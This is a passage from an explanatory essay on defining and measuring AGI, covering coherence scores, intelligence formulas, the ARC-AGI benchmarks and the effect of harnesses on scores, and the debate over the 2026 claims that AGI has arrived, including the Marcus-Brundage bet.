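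At $p = 0.5$, the formula averages the square roots of the scores, which gives about 7, and squares the result to get 49. At $p = 0$, it multiplies the scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. At $p = -1$, it uses 1 divided by each score, which grows without limit as a score approaches zero and brings the mean down to zero. Under the last two rules, GPT-5's one zero therefore makes its overall score zero, whatever its other nine scores are.

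Fourati avoids choosing one exponent by averaging over all of them from −1 to 1:

$$\text{coherence score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp.$$

This gives GPT-5 about 24% and GPT-4 about 7%. Fourati used an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5 and replaced each zero with a tiny positive number, so he reports a geometric mean of 16% instead of 0%. That 16% depends mostly on the replacement value, which was a millionth of full marks. With a thousandth, the geometric mean would be about 31%. The final score depends less on the replacement and would still be about 22% with a true zero.

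A single gap lowers the coherence score sharply. A system with full marks for nine abilities and a zero for memory storage would average 90%, but its coherence score would be less than 40%. Fourati defends this by comparing intelligence to a machine that is limited by its weakest part, and points out that human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory. He also notes that GPT-5's coherence score of 24% is closer than its average of 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, where different versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because a share of puzzles solved and a mean of ten abilities are different quantities and can be close by coincidence.

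Because this rule is so sensitive to zeros, a zero should reflect a real lack of ability, but some zeros depend on pass marks. One point of the reasoning score requires fewer than 15 errors on a card-sorting test in which the model must infer a hidden rule and notice when it changes. GPT-5 got no credit for this test, and Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean would lower its reasoning score from 70% to 19%. With a pass on the test, the same calculation gives 76%, so a single error could change the score by 57 percentage points.

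The choice of abilities can matter even more than the averaging. Fourati applied the same measure to 17 published benchmarks, and Gemini 3 Pro, another 2025 model, scored 67%. The benchmarks covered mathematics, coding, video and long documents, but none tested whether the model remembered anything in a later session. Fourati accepts that such a percentage can represent progress towards AGI only if the tests cover every essential ability.

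### Which abilities matter most?

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to prioritize breadth, but say that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds objects that equal weighting is a strong claim. He argues that losing speed and losing memory should not lower a system's score equally, because a slow system can still learn and reason, while a fast one that retains nothing cannot build on its experience.

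Reynolds's alternative is to base the weights on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in humans, adjusted for which abilities depend on which others. In his illustrative version, reasoning gets 14%, general knowledge and mathematics 13% each, memory storage 7%, and speed 6%. These weights raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 64% because they favour the things it is good at. The scheme was meant to correct for missing memory, but it gives memory storage less weight than equal weighting does and makes the system without memory look better. Reynolds calls the numbers a starting point and wants evaluators to report a range of results, which would at least make the problem visible.

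Reynolds's other proposal, that general intelligence is a "homeostatic property cluster", is more promising. Philosophers of science use this term for a group of properties that occur together because of some underlying cause. Members of a biological species, for example, share many traits because they interbreed and have common ancestors, even though no single trait may be essential. If general intelligence is such a cluster, a test should check whether a system's abilities hold up over time and under stress, as well as whether it has them on the day of the test.

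He suggests measuring three things: whether the pattern of strengths and weaknesses survives changes in the test conditions, whether the system retains what it has learned, and whether it corrects its mistakes when it gets feedback. For retention, testers teach the system $N$ new items and test it at once, then again in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days, without tools. The index is

$$\text{retention} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{3}\sum_{d}\min\left(1,\frac{s_{i,d}}{s_{i,0}}\right),$$

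where $s_{i,0}$ is the immediate score on item $i$ and $s_{i,d}$ is the score after delay $d$. Suppose a system gets 80% on an item immediately, then 60%, 40% and 20%. It has kept three-quarters, a half and a quarter of what it learned, so its retention for that item is 0.5. Reynolds suggests that a person might keep 85% after a day and 70% after a week.

This index is more informative than a zero on a checklist, because it would register a machine that remembers for a day and forgets within a week. It doesn't settle how much retention an AGI needs, and Reynolds leaves any thresholds open until researchers have measured many different models.

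### Do human categories fit machines?

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory summarises how test scores vary among people, and a machine's abilities may not group in the same way. A short test can measure a broad ability in humans because people who are good at one of its narrow skills tend to be good at the others. If that pattern doesn't hold for a machine, success on the sample tasks may reveal little about the rest of the ability. GPT-5's profile already looks unlike a healthy person's, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

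Psychologists, unlike AI researchers, use "general intelligence" to refer to the correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for such correlations in the scores on 14 benchmarks of 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. Fewer than half the scores were available, so much of the analysis uses 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

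Krakauer used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. In humans, this general component typically captures 40–60% of the variation. For the 19 models, it captured 90%, partly because newer models are better at everything. It still captured 77% after he removed the trend over time.

The "fall" in his title refers to the general component, which captured 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer suggests that developers had stopped following the same recipe and begun to specialise. This is plausible, but with seven models in each group, a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference. A second component seemed to appear among the reasoning models released from late 2024, but he had only four models from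 that period and could not confirm it statistically.

He also reports that most pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively once he removes the general component, and infers that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But removing that component produces much of the negative correlation by itself. When five tests contribute about equally to the general component, as these do, what remains of each model's scores must sum to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25, close to his figure of −0.24. It is more interesting that competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming.

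This shows why the psychologists' sense of "general intelligence" can't define AGI, since a group of uniformly poor models could have a very strong general component. It doesn't show that human categories are wrong for machines, because the five benchmarks leave out long-term memory, sight and hearing, where GPT-5 was weak. Hendrycks and colleagues also have a reasonable reply to worries about human correlations. Reasoning predicts a lot about people, but they give it no extra weight because it may not predict the same things about machines. A list of required abilities can define AGI well even if the abilities are unrelated, provided that each one matters and the tests measure it properly.

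### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a different set of ten abilities. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and suppressing an impulse. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list includes learning as a separate ability, but not mathematics or literacy, and gives far more prominence to social understanding. Burnell and colleagues leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and networks. This omission suits open models, whose scores would otherwise vary with each user's computer.

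Their plan has three steps. Testers first give the system a wide range of independently checked tasks that have never been public. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they report the percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty. They don't combine these percentages into a total score, so a high score on one faculty can't hide a low score on another, and a zero on one doesn't cancel the rest.

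Burnell and colleagues describe several possible profiles, including one above the human median on all ten faculties and one at the 99th percentile on all ten, but they don't set either as the threshold for AGI. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities correlate, so the real share would be higher, but still well under half. A machine with the above-median profile would therefore be a better all-rounder than most of the people it was compared with.

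The two groups also disagree about tools. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work, and it may not be possible to separate them. A model that kept reliable notes could then do well on memory, whereas the 2025 test would give it no credit. They acknowledge that their approach awkwardly implies a model becomes more intelligent when someone writes a better harness for it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

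When Burnell and colleagues published their plan in March 2026, many of the necessary tests did not exist. They considered the existing benchmarks too patchy, and often too public, for a reliable profile. The largest gaps were in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for outside researchers to design tests of those five abilities, with results due that June.

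## Can AGI be defined by how efficiently a machine learns?

A test based on jobs or mental abilities measures what a machine can do when it is tested. A machine that picked up a skill in an hour gets the same score as one that needed a million examples. Some researchers prefer to define intelligence by how well a machine copes with situations it has not met before, or by how little practice it needs to master them.

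### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter worked out the most general version of this idea in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, quotes their informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds with new observations and rewards. The score of an agent $\pi$ is

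$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

The sum runs over $E$, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter base this preference on Occam's razor. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, and it misses rewards while it finds out. Agents that learn faster therefore score higher, although the formula has no term for learning.

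Suppose there were only three environments, with unrealistically short programs.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a signal | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Escaping from a maze | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Trading with a rival | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |

The specialist, which can only copy signals, scores 1/4, or 0.25. The generalist scores slightly less, at 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.244.

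Nobody can calculate the exact score, because there are infinitely many environments and the calculation requires finding the shortest program for each one. That would mean trying programs in order of length, but some run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify which. Researchers can only approximate the measure by testing agents on a sample of environments. For example, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which is on the AGI Society's list of proposed tests, generates interactive environments automatically and can accommodate agents of very different ability and speed.

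A program's length also depends on the language it is written in or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, the reference machine that runs it. In a language with a built-in command for trading, the trading environment might take 2 bits and copying a signal might take 5 bits. The specialist's score would then fall to 1/32, or about 0.03, while the generalist's would stay at 0.244, reversing their ranking without any change to either agent.

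Switching between two general-purpose languages changes every complexity by at most some fixed number of bits. But that number may be in the hundreds, and each bit changes an environment's weight in the score by a factor of two. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this makes the score entirely subjective. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that always repeats the same action, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as you like. That machine gives a very short program to an environment that permanently withholds all reward from any agent that behaves differently. Nobody would choose such a machine in practice, but the theory doesn't identify a right one or specify what score would make an agent an AGI.

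### Skill per unit of experience

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill, however broad, is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can increase a system's skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. A chess program's victories may reflect its programmers' intelligence more than its own. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its initial knowledge, how much experience it had, and how far the task differed from its training.

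His full formula averages over many tasks and many possible courses of training. For one task and one course of training, it comes down to roughly

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{S \times G}{P + E}.$$

$S$ is the level of skill reached. $G$ is the difficulty of generalising, measured as the share of the solution that the training examples do not reveal. If they reveal all of it, $G$ is zero, and so is the efficiency of a system that memorises them. $P$ is the relevant knowledge the system had at the start, and $E$ is the relevant information it received while learning. Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task where $G$ is 0.5, and both start with $P$ at 0.1. They would get the same score on an ordinary test, but if one needed experience of 0.3 and the other 3.9, their efficiencies are 1 and 0.1.

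Chollet's exact measure is also impossible to compute, since he defines these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs. It is less ambitious than Legg and Hutter's in that it applies only to a stated scope of tasks. Chollet thought human-like intelligence should be judged on the kinds of tasks humans can learn.

Ng argues that learning efficiency is separate from intelligence. He imagines a language model with frozen weights and deterministic outputs. It cannot learn, but if it reliably solves a class of problems, he would call it intelligent with respect to them. The disagreement matters for AGI because a machine that learned like a gifted child, but had not yet been taught anything, might do well by Chollet's measure and fail every test of economic value.

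### Why the ARC puzzles kept changing

Along with his definition, Chollet published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Chollet couldn't measure prior knowledge and experience exactly, so he tried to hold them constant. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as counting and recognising objects, and every test-taker sees the same few examples.

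People found the puzzles easy. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual contest built around them. Machines did much worse. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on those tasks rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's contest, well short of the 85% target. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then brought a large improvement.

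By then the designers had been working on a replacement for three years. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that some of the original tasks could be solved by brute force, with a computer trying huge numbers of candidate rules until one fit the examples. Solving tasks this way is not evidence of progress towards AGI. ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but used tasks that are harder to solve by brute force. At least two members of the public had solved each task without training. The winning contest entry in 2025 scored 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% a year later, and that the best reached 91.25%.

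*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the next version, warns that even a carefully built set of fixed puzzles becomes vulnerable as developers expand their training data to target it. In Chollet's formula, this increases $P$, but the test doesn't measure the increase. Harder puzzles don't solve this problem, so Chollet's colleagues at ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the contest and the benchmarks, replaced the puzzles with games.

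### ARC-AGI-3

A player in ARC-AGI-3 sees a simple two-dimensional scene and can take certain actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to try things, notice what changes, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to achieve it. The games are turn-based and have several levels. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, describes a full set of more than 1,000 levels in over 150 environments.

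The score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions it takes. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. If that median is 40 and a model takes 80, the model needed twice as much experience of the game, regardless of how much computing it used. Action counts are a rough stand-in for $E$ in Chollet's formula.

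When ARC Prize (2026) launched the benchmark on 25 March, it reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The human score means that people can solve all the games, not that a typical person does. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the logs that the average human tester scored 48%. The human baseline excludes everyone who failed a level, so matching it is harder than matching the average participant.

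GPT-6 Astra passed ARC-AGI-3 in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter designed for OpenAI's models. In an adapter run at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understood a game, it usually needed about as many actions as a person, although ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra also invented a compact notation for recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

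These are strong results on Chollet's criterion, but they cover only half the denominator because no score adjusts for $P$, the enormous store of knowledge Astra already had from its training. People also bring years of experience, including with video games, so the comparison isn't obviously unfair, but it doesn't measure $P$. If developers trained a model on thousands of similar games, it would need fewer actions without becoming a better learner in general.

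Systems built for the contest illustrate this. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. This score is higher than GPT-6 Astra's with the standard harness, although the conditions differed. Few people would conclude that Tufa Labs' system is closer to AGI than Astra, which can also do research mathematics.

### One model, two scores

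In a standard-harness run, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning, in a form outsiders can't read, and summarises long conversations so that they fit in the context window.

OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores use a standard setup without provider-specific settings so that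 comparisons are fair. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both kinds of setup.

Later models show the same gap.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The later standard scores come from Faisal. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Fable without naming the harness, but the gap from 81.2% suggests this run used an adapter. The harness also changes the ranking. Fable leads with the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads with adapters, where the differences are very small.

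The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role in its title. Astra far outscored GPT-5.6 Sol with either setup. With the standard harness, Astra's official score was 62.7% and Sol's was 7.8%. With settings similar to those behind Astra's 99.9%, Sol reached only 38.3%, though on a different set of games. The 99.9% reflects Astra and its adapter together, so comparing it with Sol's 7.8% would be misleading.

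The amount of reasoning affected Astra's score much less with the adapter. In the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% on the "low" setting and 62.7% on the maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% on every setting. The 96.7% came with reasoning turned off, a setting on which Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness. If there was no private reasoning to preserve, much of the gain must have come from handling the conversation's history better. The 99.9% run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

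The right score depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. None of these models qualifies by that standard. For a comparison with people, the adapter seems fairer, because the human testers didn't forget their thoughts after every move. Someone who plays a game badly when forced to rely on written notes may still have learned it. The long-term memory tests are meant to check whether a model remembers the game the following week, which neither setup measures.

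Smaller models have not made the same progress. ARC Prize lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 57.5% and 0.42%. Some of the drop may also be due to their harnesses, but it is so large that ARC-AGI-3's games probably test something ARC-AGI-2's grids didn't.

ARC Prize said at the launch that a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after Astra's result. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and no set of small games covers every skill. Its benchmarks are meant to find what AI systems still lack, so they are better for ruling out AGI than for confirming it.

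A successor, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test invention, meaning the creation of new ideas rather than the use of known ones. This could change which people machines are compared with, because the earlier versions used tasks that were easy for ordinary people, and most people rarely invent anything important. A machine could fail a hard enough test of invention and still learn as efficiently as the average adult.

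### The argument that AGI is always relative

Legg and Hutter's ranking depends on the choice of reference machine, Chollet's measure depends on the chosen scope of tasks, and ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on the choice of games. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that every definition must make such a choice. He treats AGI as a relation between an agent $A$ and four other things: a family of tasks, a distribution $D$ specifying how often each task comes up, a scoring rule $\Pi$, and a budget $B$ of computing, memory, practice, time and tools. Astra's two scores fit this scheme well, since the adapter in effect gave it a larger memory budget.

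An agent has to satisfy nine axioms to qualify. It must be broad, adapt to new tasks, benefit from earlier ones, combine skills and withstand small changes. It must also pursue goals, make good use of tools, judge its own chances of success and respect constraints. The axiom of breadth is

$$\Pr_{\tau \sim D}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \geq \theta\big) \geq 1 - \delta.$$

The agent must have a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of reaching the pass mark $\theta$ on a task $\tau$ drawn at random from $D$. If $\delta$ is 10%, it may fail one task in ten.

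Majumdar's central theorem is that an agent can qualify as AGI under one distribution of tasks and fail under another. The proof assumes only that the agent does better at some tasks than others, and it uses two distributions with a single task each. A related theorem shows that if every distribution over a finite set of tasks is allowed, an agent's lowest possible average is its score on its worst task. Both theorems are correct but unsurprising, and they apply equally to people, since an excellent surgeon may be bad at chess. Majumdar concludes that predicting when AGI will arrive is a category error, but this follows only for predictions that leave the tasks and scoring unspecified. Someone can still predict when a model will pass 90% of a named set of tasks within a named budget.

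His theorem doesn't support his further claim that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can stop an agent from qualifying. It assumes that the agent fails at least one task, and the proof mixes in more of that task until the failure rate exceeds $\delta$, which requires a shift larger than $\delta$. A small shift is enough only if the agent is already close to the limit. Testers can use the gap between the agent's failure rate and the limit as a safety margin. For example, an agent that fails 2% of tasks and is allowed to fail 10% will still pass after any shift of up to 8 percentage points, measured as the largest change in the probability of any group of tasks.

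His theorem against universal robustness has a similar gap. He concludes that an agent is not robust if a permitted change, such as rewording the question, makes it noticeably worse at any nonzero share of tasks. That is true only if the robustness axiom allows no failures. If it allows failures on 5% of tasks, an agent that does noticeably worse on 1% still satisfies it.

Another theorem concerns an agent trained on $n$ practice tasks drawn at random from $D$. The expected gap between its average score on those tasks and on new ones is at most $\sqrt{2I/n}$, where $I$ measures how much information the trained agent retains about the particular practice tasks. For 200 tasks and an $I$ of 1, the expected gap is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The inequality implies that practice scores are a better guide to performance on new tasks when $I$ is small, because an agent that has retained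 little about the particular practice tasks cannot have simply memorised them. Majumdar says instead that practice results are unreliable evidence when $I$ is small.

Majumdar argues that no procedure using a finite number of tasks can reliably tell whether an agent qualifies for every possible distribution of tasks. This is a problem near the pass mark, where distinguishing a failure rate of 9.99% from one of 10.01% would take an enormous sample. Ordinary statistics work away from the pass mark. If an agent fails none of 300 randomly drawn tasks, its true failure rate is very probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% or more would produce that result less than 5% of the time.

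One of Majumdar's theorems is that AGI is undecidable. He fixes the tasks, distribution, scoring rule and budget, and assumes that agents and tasks have finite descriptions, that a computer can simulate how they interact, and that some agents qualify while others don't. He then applies Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can take the code of any possible program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. An agent therefore can't have an infallible procedure for certifying itself and every possible successor. But Rice's theorem applies to programs with no limit on their running time. If the budget caps the time and the list of tasks is finite, one could in principle run any agent on every task and count its passes, so the proof needs further assumptions. Even where the theorem holds, it rules out only a universal method that works from code.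 Researchers can still test a particular model on tasks drawn from an agreed distribution.

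## Has AGI already arrived, and why do the answers differ?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Many researchers immediately disagreed, although they were looking at the same test results.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

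Brockman hedged on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed it had, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He was no more exact about which model qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

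The AGI Society points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Journalists supplied different definitions for them. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, set Brockman's claim beside the charter's "most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says he used "systems generally smarter than humans" and attributes that phrase to the charter, which doesn't contain it. Readers of the first article would look for evidence about jobs, while readers of the second would have to work out what "smarter" means.

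Huang made his claim without qualification. In his post, he credited more than 100,000 Nvidia chips with training Astra and promised that 400,000 more were coming. The head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, had called the town "the birthplace of AGI", and Huang's post was a reply. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. These ties are a good reason to ask Huang for evidence, though they don't make him wrong.

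According to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Huang had declared AGI twice before. In March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, he defined it as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, a standard the September post didn't mention. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could meet that standard in theory, but that this would remain hypothetical until one person with a model, or an agent by itself, had built such a business.

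### The replies

The AI critic Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, and accused him of trying to settle a scientific question by corporate decree.

Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports two more objections. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but this counts against Astra only if an AGI must match people at everything. Google DeepMind's levels, for example, require a system to reach the standard on most tasks, so a few trivial failures wouldn't disqualify it. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney does not think Astra is an AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by.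 That is a reason to withhold a verdict, and it applies equally to the claim that Astra is definitely not an AGI.

The economist Basil Halperin argues that if investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise by roughly one percentage point for each point of extra growth. Growth of 10% a year would imply real rates near 10%. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, but Astra's release added little. Halperin attributes part of the rise to spending on data centres. He also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fall by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases.

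Bond prices are reasonable evidence of the expected economic effects of AI, but much weaker evidence of its ability, which can advance well before adoption does. Halperin also tested ability more directly by asking GPT-5.6, an earlier model than Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

### Astra and the historic tests

In the week after Huang's post, the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. It started from the view that no test is generally accepted.

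The oldest test is Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell the machine from a person. The AGI Society had no result for Astra and relied on earlier GPT models. The best-known result is from 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations, and the judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, according to *Artificial General Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article reposted on a blog. Five minutes of small talk is a limited sample of what a person can do, and a judge who knew which weaknesses to probe might do better with an hour.

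The AGI Society again had only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Lovelace test. To pass, a machine must produce something its designers cannot explain from its design. The test was demanding when Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues proposed it, because programmers then wrote their programs' rules by hand. The developers of a large neural network can seldom explain why it produced one sentence rather than another, so the test is now much easier to pass, and passing it is weaker evidence of intelligence.

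Other tests on the list fit Astra badly. The coffee test, for instance, would require connecting it to a robot. In Goertzel's robot student test, a machine must enrol at a university, take the same classes as the other students and earn a degree. Language models can pass degree-level exams, but they do so without attending the classes, so their results don't show that they can accumulate knowledge over years or remember what a tutor said last month. To pass Nils Nilsson's employment test, a machine must do economically important jobs at least as well as the people who hold them, so all the questions about OpenAI's charter apply here too.

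Astra has many results in reasoning, software, science and computer use, including 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, with tools allowed. The AGI Society notes that nobody has evaluated Astra directly on several of the other proposed dimensions. It also warns against giving one model credit for another's work. A company's models can together do almost everything even if no single model can. Within days of the AGI claims, for example, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it.

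### The ten Marcus–Brundage tasks

When Marcus rejected Huang's claim, he referred to a list he had drawn up long before Astra. On 30 December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. They set out ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, it makes sense to take Brundage's side only if you think the chance of eight successes is above 10/11, or about 91%.

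A panel of judges will decide what is technically feasible at a modest cost. The suggested figure is about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The table gives an estimate of where each task stood in early December 2026.

| Task | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its plot and characters | Unclear | Knowing when to laugh is harder to test than a plot summary |
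| Read new novels and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably | Models can take in a whole novel and read very well |
| Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality with no invented facts | Unclear | The prose is easier than the accuracy |
| Master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Partly | Models have learned ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, which are small and turn-based |
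| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Probably | An agent can look up every case it cites |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description | Unclear | Few human programmers could do this |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, almost unaided | Not shown | No such books |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays almost unaided | Not shown | No such screenplays |
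| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries almost unaided | Arguably | Major mathematical results in late 2026 |
| Turn proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check | Very probably | Large formalisation projects in autumn 2026 |

The last task has changed most. After mathematicians criticised the original wording, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that rest entirely or nearly entirely on existing libraries of formal mathematics, and suggested requiring success on 20 out of 20 papers from different fields. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had taken 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Twenty ordinary papers look easy by comparison, but the judges would still want to see all 20 formalised.

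Nobel-calibre discovery is harder to judge. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Few results in mathematics are more important, but Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof may not meet the condition of "little or no human involvement". A better candidate is the counterexample Anthropic posted on 2 December, which settles the invariant subspace problem, an old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the argument and researchers confirmed it. The judges would still have to decide whether mathematics counts as science for this purpose, and whether answering an old question, however hard, shifts a paradigm.

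Their decision could settle the bet. A system that succeeded at everything except the books and the screenplays would have eight tasks. Without the discovery task, it would have seven and would need to write a great book or screenplay to reach eight. AI has met two to five of the ten tasks by the table's estimates, but no single system has met them all. Marcus put Astra's total at one or two in September, according to an anonymous summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*. A generous judge would now give it a higher total, but still fewer than eight.

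Marcus and Brundage say they chose four tasks for ordinary adults, two for experts and four at the limit of human ability. A person who could do all six easier tasks would still need to do two of the hardest four to pass, which hardly anyone alive could do. Forrester reasonably objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. Passing would be very strong evidence that a machine has general intelligence, but failing is only weak evidence that it lacks it, because nearly all people would fail too.

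Forrester also says that Marcus helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult and then shifted the debate to these harder tasks. But the bet is about ten months older than that definition.

### The case for yes

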